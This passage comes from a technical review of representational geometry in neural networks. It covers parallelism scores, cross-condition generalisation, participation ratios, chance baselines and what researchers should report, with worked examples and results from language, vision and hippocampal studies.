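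The difference between sessions remained when Zeng and Wang equalised the overall length of the activity vectors, and when they removed features that responded strongly to context, response or reward. The scores were also higher than those obtained after shuffling the features separately within each condition. However, larger models produced more sessions with inference and also had higher context PS before the word, so comparing sessions pooled across models partly compares large models with small ones. Comparing trials within the successful sessions avoids this problem. Context coding was less parallel on trials that the model got wrong, although many of those errors may have come just after a reversal, when the context was still uncertain.

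### Changing the training and the geometry

To get evidence beyond correlation, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models with two methods, both of which kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

The first method taught the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions of the task. Training and testing used different made-up words, and the training loss excluded the first trial after each reversal. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the context PS rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CCGP rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Most of the change was in the middle and higher layers.

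This experiment shows that learning the task can make context coding more parallel without any instruction to do so. Training could have changed parallel coding and inference independently, so the experiment does not establish that parallel coding improved inference.

The second method changed the geometry directly by penalising low cosines between coding vectors for the same variable, separately for context, response and reward. It used no prediction loss. The proportion of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent, about 2.7 times the original, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

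Zeng and Wang repeated the experiment with the penalty applied to different layers:

| Layers with the penalty | Gain in accuracy on the first inference trial | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Higher | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.005 |

Applying the penalty to the higher layers raised their PS to about 0.87. Applying it to the lower layers raised their PS from 0.14 to 0.28 but did not consistently change later layers. The weak effect on accuracy suggests that extra training with the same labels is not enough, and that it matters where the geometry changes.

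This is stronger evidence for a causal role than the first experiment, but the penalty also gave the models information about the task. Zeng and Wang computed the coding vectors by grouping trials by their true context, which the prompt never stated. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by getting better at identifying the context, which could improve its responses even if parallel directions had no benefit of their own. The lower-layer result does not rule this out, since those layers may have too little information about earlier trials to identify the context. A more decisive control would use the same labels to make the contexts easier to distinguish without aligning their coding directions.

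### Parallelism before and after a nonlinear step

The activation function can also change the PS. Yang and colleagues proved that, in their very wide networks, the PS of the units' outputs is a factor between 0 and 1 times the PS of the units' weighted sums.

A single ReLU unit shows why parallelism falls. Suppose its weighted sums are −2 for red circles, −1 for red triangles, 1 for blue circles and 2 for blue triangles. Changing a circle to a triangle adds 1 to the sum in both colours. After rectification, the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the unit signals shape only in blue pictures. Other units signal it only in red ones, so the shape coding vectors for the two colours become less parallel. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, rectification reduces a PS of 1 to 0.47 and a PS of 0.6 to 0.32 when the condition means are centred and shape and colour are equally strong.

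They tested the idea in two pretrained models by replacing the activation function in one MLP at a time with the identity function. The proof does not cover the original activation function, GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth. They measured the PS in the residual stream just after the modified block, then restored GELU before testing another block.

In the vision model DINOv3, the parallelism score (PS) was measured on 4,000 computer-generated images of red and blue cubes and spheres, using activity averaged over all the tokens in each image. Removing the nonlinearity raised or preserved the PS for shape in all 24 blocks. In the unmodified model, the PS tended to increase with depth, as Yang and colleagues' theory of linear networks predicts.

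A test of the language model Gemma 4 E2B covered 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Each language pair had 80 pairs of translated words, with one coding vector per word pair and 3,160 cosines between pairs of these vectors. The model processed each word on its own, and its activations were recorded at the word's last token, after the final block. Removing that block's nonlinearity raised the parallelism score (PS) for all 18 language pairs, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242.

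The change also slightly improved transfer. Yang and colleagues trained a linear decoder to distinguish the two languages using 40 of the word pairs, then tested it on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent, and 17 of the 18 decoders did at least as well as before. The exception was the decoder for French and Spanish, whose accuracy fell from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent.

A decoder can be 94 per cent accurate at a PS of only 0.207 because coding vectors that are weakly aligned with each other can still share a useful direction. The decoder learns from 40 word pairs, and averaging their coding vectors reduces the variation between individual words. If the vectors have equal lengths and any two have a cosine of 0.207, the average of 40 has a cosine of about 0.43 with a new vector. At a PS of 0.242, that value rises to about 0.47.

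These results agree with the theory but do not directly measure the attenuation factor. The residual stream also contains the outputs of attention and earlier blocks, and removing GELU changes how much the MLP adds to the stream. Deleting the MLP's contribution would help show whether the gain comes specifically from removing the nonlinearity. The experiment changed the model only while collecting activity for the decoder, so it does not show that the model would work better without GELU.

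### Concepts compared with individual samples

Averaging many examples also gave higher parallelism in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 25 vision models and 19 language models by testing whether the vector from one input to another, such as from a cat to a dog, pointed the same way in two models.

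Different models have different coordinates, so the researchers first reduced the models' activity to the same number of dimensions and whitened it, which gives each remaining dimension equal variance. They then rotated one model's space to match the other's, using separate inputs to find the rotation. They represented concepts by the average activity over all members of a class, and used photographs and their captions as individual samples.

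| Models compared | Mean cosine between concepts | Mean cosine between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.49 | 0.31 |

For samples, the corresponding values were near zero in networks with random weights, so alignment alone did not produce the similarity. Shang, Tang and colleagues suggest that samples combine several concepts, so their geometry is a noisier version of the concepts' geometry. Averaging over a class also removes variation between its members, which is why condition means can have a higher parallelism score than individual pairs. However, the concepts and samples came from different datasets, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

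These cosines compare the same change in two models, whereas the usual PS compares it in two contexts within one model. The cosines can be high even if the direction from circle to triangle differs between red and blue pictures in both models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a measure closer to the usual PS, comparing the vectors between concepts when the same language model received different prompts. The PS between these vectors and those from a prompt with 120 examples rose from 0.84 with one example to 0.97 with 24.

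### The participation ratio in pretrained models

Researchers have measured the PR in several large or pretrained models, but mostly to study how evenly activity is spread across dimensions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) calculated it from the total squared activity of each MLP unit in a language model with 2 billion parameters. By this measure, the paper's proposed design used about 1,000 dimensions in the middle layers. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calculated a PR from the absolute coordinates of the vectors that tell an image generator what to produce. The values ranged from about 18 out of 1,152 dimensions to 496 out of 1,024.

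Neither formula uses covariance eigenvalues, so rotating the activity can change the result. A vector with coordinates (1, 1) has a PR of 2 under either formula, but after a 45-degree rotation it lies along one axis and has a PR of 1. Both formulas measure how evenly activity spreads over individual units or coordinates, not how many directions the differences between inputs span.

Low dimension can also indicate failed training. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) trained eight copies of a GPT-2-sized model, differing only in starting weights and data order. Five trained successfully and had a PR of 98 to 107 in the early layers. The three that trained poorly had a PR of 30 to 46 and predicted text less accurately. Their units also scored higher on a test of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it. A researcher looking only for compact, easily interpreted activity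 could have preferred the failed models.

These studies do not test whether the PR follows PS or CCGP across contexts, and the reversal task shows why it might not. Suppose four words have activity vectors that are equally far apart, and context adds the same perpendicular vector to each. If the words give three eigenvalues of 1 and context gives an eigenvalue of g, the PR over the eight condition means is (3 + g)²/(3 + g²). As g increases from 0 to 1, the PR rises from 3 to 4, so a stronger abstract code for context would raise the PR even though the code stays factorised.

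## How to interpret low values

In Gemma 4 E2B, pairs of languages had a parallelism score (PS) of only about 0.2, yet accuracy on new word pairs was 94 per cent. Unrelated coding directions that line up slightly by chance could produce the same score. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what score unrelated directions would give and how well the activity separates the conditions.

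### What counts as chance

If two coding vectors point in random directions among N units, their cosine is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this rule as a baseline for text embeddings and notes that over 99.7 per cent of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. For 1,000 units, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so fewer than 2 in 1,000 random pairs would have a cosine of at least 0.1 or at most −0.1, compared with about a third of pairs for 100 units. Averaging over more contexts narrows the range. With four contexts, the PS is an average of six cosines, and its standard deviation for 1,000 units is about 0.013.

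A score can be well above chance and still indicate weak parallelism. With two contexts and perpendicular shared and interaction components, a PS of 0.1 means that the interaction component accounts for 45 per cent of the coding vectors' squared length. A significance test can show that the contexts share some direction, but not that the shared part is large.

The 1/√N rule assumes that the units vary independently and that no single unit dominates the dot product, a condition that *Axis Tour* (2024) states formally. The rule is accurate when these assumptions hold. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) tested it on 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional embeddings, after transforming them so that the dimensions were uncorrelated and had equal variance. One divided by the variance of the cosines was 310, close to the predicted 300.

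Units in a trained layer are usually correlated. For two unrelated vectors from activity with covariance matrix C, the average squared dot product is Tr(C²), and the product of their average squared lengths is Tr(C)². The variance of the cosine is therefore about Tr(C²)/Tr(C)², which is one divided by the participation ratio (PR). The chance rule becomes

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ 1/√PR

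In a layer of 1,000 units with a PR of 20, the cosines between unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of 0.22, so about two-thirds of unrelated pairs would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. This PR has to be computed from responses to many different inputs, because the PR of four condition means cannot exceed 3.

Shared offsets can also move the chance level away from zero. Rectified units never output negative numbers, so two unrelated vectors of rectified Gaussian activity have a cosine of about 0.32. A coding vector is the difference between two activity vectors, so an offset they share cancels, but an offset that differs between the two values of the variable remains. If every triangle in an image set is slightly brighter than every circle, brightness adds the same vector to the coding vector for shape in every context. If the rest of the coding vector is random and three times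 as long as this offset, the expected PS is 0.1, even though the network has no consistent code for shape itself.

With only four conditions, a permutation test on the condition means cannot produce a p-value below 1/6, because exchanging their labels gives only six distinct scores. If the researcher reports the higher-scoring of the two possible pairings, the expected score for unrelated activity rises from zero to about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.09 in a layer with a PR of 20.

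### Choosing a baseline

Because these complications depend on the data, researchers usually estimate the chance level by simulation. Bernardi and colleagues used two methods on their monkey recordings, one of which was a shuffled baseline. They randomly reassigned condition labels to trials, separately for each neuron, and recomputed the PS 1,000 times. The shuffled condition means differ only through sampling noise, so the baseline gives the scores to expect when activity contains no information about the conditions.

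Their random-geometry baseline keeps the conditions distinct but moves each condition mean to a random location, then rescales the arrangement to preserve the total variance between conditions. A decoder can usually still read the variable, so this baseline tests for consistent coding directions beyond decodability. For cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), they also shuffled the unit labels within each condition's cloud of samples, which preserves its shape but changes its orientation. For each measure, they showed the baseline with the larger standard deviation.

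Either method can make the chance range too narrow if the units are correlated. Shuffling each neuron separately destroys correlations, which mattered little for Bernardi and colleagues because they had recorded few of the neurons at the same time. In an artificial network, where every unit is recorded at once, a researcher can instead shuffle the labels of whole activity vectors, or draw random condition means from a distribution with the layer's measured covariance. For 1,000 units with a PR of 20, these changes increase the standard deviation of a single cosine from 0.03 to 0.22.

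Scores for other groupings of the same conditions cannot replace a baseline. Comparing them shows which variables have the most parallel codes in a dataset, but not what scores unstructured activity would produce. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that scores for the 35 groupings of eight conditions are correlated, since many groupings partly overlap.

None of these baselines shows whether training created the structure. Testing that requires comparing the trained network with the raw inputs and with an untrained network of the same architecture. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a linear decoder could read a simple input feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

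The PS of raw images can depend on details that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the background color. Suppose the images show pure red or pure blue shapes on a black background. Changing a red circle to a red triangle affects only the red channel, and the same change in blue affects only the blue channel, so the PS for shape is 0. On a white background, changing the red shape affects the green and blue channels, and changing the blue shape affects the red and green channels. Because both changes affect the green channel, the PS is 0.5.

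The two baselines can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose the inputs have a PS of 0.6, which rectification in a very wide untrained layer could reduce to about 0.32, according to the formula from Yang and colleagues. If the layer has a PS of 0.45 after training, it is more parallel than it was before training but less parallel than the inputs.

### When parallelism and transfer disagree

In the formula, transfer error depends on the PS multiplied by the distance between the condition means in the new context, measured in standard deviations of the noise along the decoder's direction. The table applies the formula to several combinations of PS and distance. The third column gives the accuracy of an ideal decoder trained in the new context, where the coding directions match by definition.

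| PS | Separation of the means | Accuracy when trained in the same context | Accuracy when trained in the other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 standard deviations | almost 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 10 standard deviations | almost 100% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 1 standard deviation | 69% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 standard deviations | 60% | 60% |

At a PS of 0.2, the coding directions are 78 degrees apart, and the decoder captures only a fifth of the separation between circles and triangles. If that separation is ten standard deviations, the decoder captures two, which puts each mean one standard deviation from the boundary and gives 84 per cent accuracy. With a PS of 0.9 and a separation of one standard deviation, the decoder captures nearly all of the separation, but accuracy is only about 67 per cent because the separation is small.

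Comparing the last two columns helps to diagnose poor transfer. If accuracy is low in both, the variable is weakly coded in the new context, and better alignment would hardly help. If only transfer accuracy is low, the coding direction or the threshold has changed. To find out which, the researcher can centre the activity in the new context and test the decoder again. Improved accuracy suggests that the threshold had changed, and any remaining gap suggests a change in direction or elongated noise.

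*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) makes a similar prediction for a decoder that assigns each sample to the nearer of two class centres. It calculates transfer error from the distances between condition means, the size of the noise and the uncertainty in the estimated means. The predictions also matched the performance of a support vector machine well. Partial alignment can be a compromise, because fully aligned codes for two objects would make transfer easy but make it impossible to read out which object a value belonged to.

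The overlap measure covers the whole map of positions, so it can be low even if two maps share a usable left–right direction. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports an example from hippocampal recordings of participants who steered an avatar to chase prey on a screen. The ten main directions of activity for the avatar's position explained 70.7 per cent of the variance in the avatar's own maps, but only 12.4 per cent in the maps for the prey being chased. A left–right decoder trained on the avatar's position was still 73 per cent accurate for that prey.

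### Three causes of a low participation ratio

A network may have a low PR because it codes a few variables cleanly, because it has collapsed onto one task, or because one variable takes up most of the variance. For a task with two variables, the PR of the condition means could be:

| Cause | PR | Can a decoder read colour? | Share of variance: shape, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour coded cleanly and equally | 2 | Yes | 50%, 50% |
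| Collapse onto shape | 1 | No | 100%, 0% |
| Shape moves the activity ten times as far as colour | 1.02 | Yes, if noise is small | 99%, 1% |

Researchers can distinguish collapse from the other two causes by measuring held-out decoding accuracy for every variable. They can then distinguish equal coding from dominance by measuring the share of variance due to each variable. Lampinen and colleagues measure this share by fitting a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the value of one variable. Researchers also need the PS or CCGP for each variable to confirm that the coding is clean, because the PR is calculated without the condition labels.

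Lampinen and colleagues found that dominance can look much like collapse. They trained networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each feature determined one output, so both were equally important to the task, and the networks learned both perfectly. However, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

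A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four components.

Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated, so the order of learning explained only part of the imbalance. A network can also represent the hard feature through intermediate steps, which a regression on the feature's final value would miss. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all variance related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

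Features present in 10 per cent of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it. In networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour took up the most variance in standard convolutional networks, but shape did in ResNets, although both kinds learned colour first. Two architectures that have learned the same variables could therefore differ in PR because they amplify different ones.

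### Scores below chance

A negative PS means that the interaction component is stronger than the variable's own contribution. With four contexts, the PS cannot fall below −1/3, so a score of −0.2 is more than halfway from zero to the minimum.

The PS can be negative even when the training labels contain no interaction. Yang and colleagues' theory of very wide ReLU networks covers the case where shape and colour are equally strong and the network learns a separate label for each. In that case, the final PS of the units' weighted sums is negative if the interaction in the inputs is more than about 3.5 times as strong as shape. The PS is about −0.5 when the interaction is ten times as strong, and it approaches −1 as the interaction grows further.

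A CCGP below chance can also reveal structure. In the hippocampal study, one decoder scored 0.32 on the prey the participant was not chasing, so reversing its answers would have made it 68 per cent accurate. A decoder trained on the chased prey scored 0.26 on the other prey. The three results fit a single left–right axis that is shared by the avatar and the chased prey and reversed for the other prey.

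The researchers compared each score with scores from data in which the left and right labels had been shuffled. They used a two-tailed test, which detects unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, and both reversals had p-values below 0.001. If they had tested only for scores above 0.5, they would have classed the reversals as failures to generalise.

A score below 0.5 does not always indicate a reversal. A decoder trained on gaze position scored 0.44 on the position of the prey that participants were not chasing, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.98). The decoding axes for gaze position and this prey's position were close to perpendicular, which is consistent with a score near 0.5.

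The task may also produce a reversed score. If the two prey tended to be on opposite sides of the screen, neurons that tracked only the chased prey would produce a reversed result for the other one. Researchers can check by measuring how the variables are correlated in the task and repeating the analysis on a balanced set of trials. In this study, the researchers fitted each neuron's firing to several positions at once to separate the maps.

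A CCGP well below chance indicates a reversed code for a variable only if an ordinary decoder can also read that variable, so ordinary decoding accuracy is another necessary check. On a perfect square, for example, CCGP for the exclusive-or (XOR) grouping is 0 only because each decoder learns shape or colour from its two training conditions and then gets the other two wrong. The low score reflects the structure of shape and colour rather than a reversed code for XOR.

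### Whether different scores mean different computations

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have very different hidden geometry. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied changes to the weights of networks with one hidden layer that leave the network's function exactly the same. They proved that the changes in their catalogue affect the hidden activity in only three ways:

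- **Scaling.** Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its activity ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect on the output.
- **Duplication.** Several copies of a unit can share its outgoing weights, so that together they contribute what the original did.
- **Addition.** New units can have outgoing weights of zero, or can cancel one another's contributions to the output.

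Changes that do not affect a network's output can greatly alter both measures. For example, suppose a network has four hidden units, for circle, triangle, red and blue, each with an activity of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. The condition means form a square. The table shows both measures after such changes.

| Change | PR | PS for shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Scale the colour units by ten | 1.02 | 1 |
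| Replace each colour unit with 100 copies | 1.02 | 1 |
| Add four idle units, one per conjunction, with an activity of 1 | 2.58 | 0.5 |
| Add the same idle units with an activity of 3 | 2.98 | 0.1 |

The last network appears to have an unrelated pattern for every condition, but its readout uses only the original four units. Conversely, if the readout uses conjunction units with an activity of 1, the PS is 0, but adding circle, triangle, red and blue units that the readout doesn't use, with an activity of 3, raises it to 0.9. The PS alone therefore does not establish whether a network uses the consistent direction or relies on memorised combinations.

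Theiss and colleagues described a network's geometry with a matrix of dot products between its hidden activity for every pair of inputs, and compared networks by correlating their matrices. They proved that for ReLU networks computing a given function, the range of possible correlations grows with the number of hidden units, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If the inputs are sufficiently independent, a network can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference matrix, whatever function it computes. For P inputs, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function, which is 5 extra units for four inputs and 4,949 for a hundred.

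These results show which geometries are possible, not which ones training produces. Theiss and colleagues also restore the link between geometry and function by considering only the equivalent versions of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Under certain conditions, these versions all have the same geometry, however wide the hidden layer is. Idle units disappear, because their incoming weights add to the sum without helping the output, and each remaining feature has a weight that reflects its contribution to the function. Training with a penalty on squared weights favours such solutions, so geometry is easier to interpret in networks trained that way, if training gets close to the minimum.

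The hidden geometry can also matter when the current outputs do not depend on it, partly because it affects what a new readout learns. According to the formula from Wakhloo and colleagues, a simple decoder learning new tasks keeps making errors even with unlimited training data if the network codes some variables much more strongly than others.

Lampinen and colleagues found a related bias in classifiers trained on the hidden activity of their networks. They used labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well, then tested the classifiers on data where the two features disagreed. When both features had been highly predictive, both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

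Geometry also affects robustness to changes in the weights. In the four-unit network, an error of 0.01 in the outgoing weight of an active colour unit changes the output by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the colour units are ten times as active. Even a unit with an outgoing weight of zero can introduce error. If its activity is 3, an error of 0.01 in that weight adds 0.03 to the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed linear networks with one hidden layer and found that the solutions with the smallest weights were the most robust to noise in the weights, and that their geometry was specific to the task.

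Robustness to noisy inputs did not restrict the geometry the way robustness to noise in the weights did. Changes that preserve a network's function cannot affect its robustness to noisy inputs, because the output stays the same for every input, noisy or not. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to noise in the weights may help explain why artificial networks and brains often develop similar representations, even though the function alone does not require it.

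A researcher can test whether a difference in geometry matters for a network's current behaviour by changing the activity and observing the output. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the average difference between activity with and without a feature. This could flip the network's answer about either feature for every test item without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller change because its two values were closer together. In the network with idle conjunction units, silencing those units would raise the PS from 0.1 to 1 without changing any output, which would show that the low score was unrelated to the network's answers.

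### What to report

A reader can interpret a low PR or PS if the report includes:

- the layer, the number of units and whether the activity comes from before or after the nonlinear function, along with any standardisation or removed dimensions;
- the number of conditions and of samples per condition, with scores both before and after correction for noise and sample size;
- the PR formula, whether its rows are condition means or single samples, and the share of variance due to each variable;
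- the rule for pairing conditions in the PS, and the individual cosines with their signs;
- a two-tailed comparison with a baseline that preserves correlations between units, plus scores for an untrained network and the raw inputs;
- held-out accuracy in each context, the separation of the condition means relative to the noise, and CCGP with its choice of training conditions;
- the variation between networks trained from different starting weights, and the result of any test that changed the activity and measured the output.
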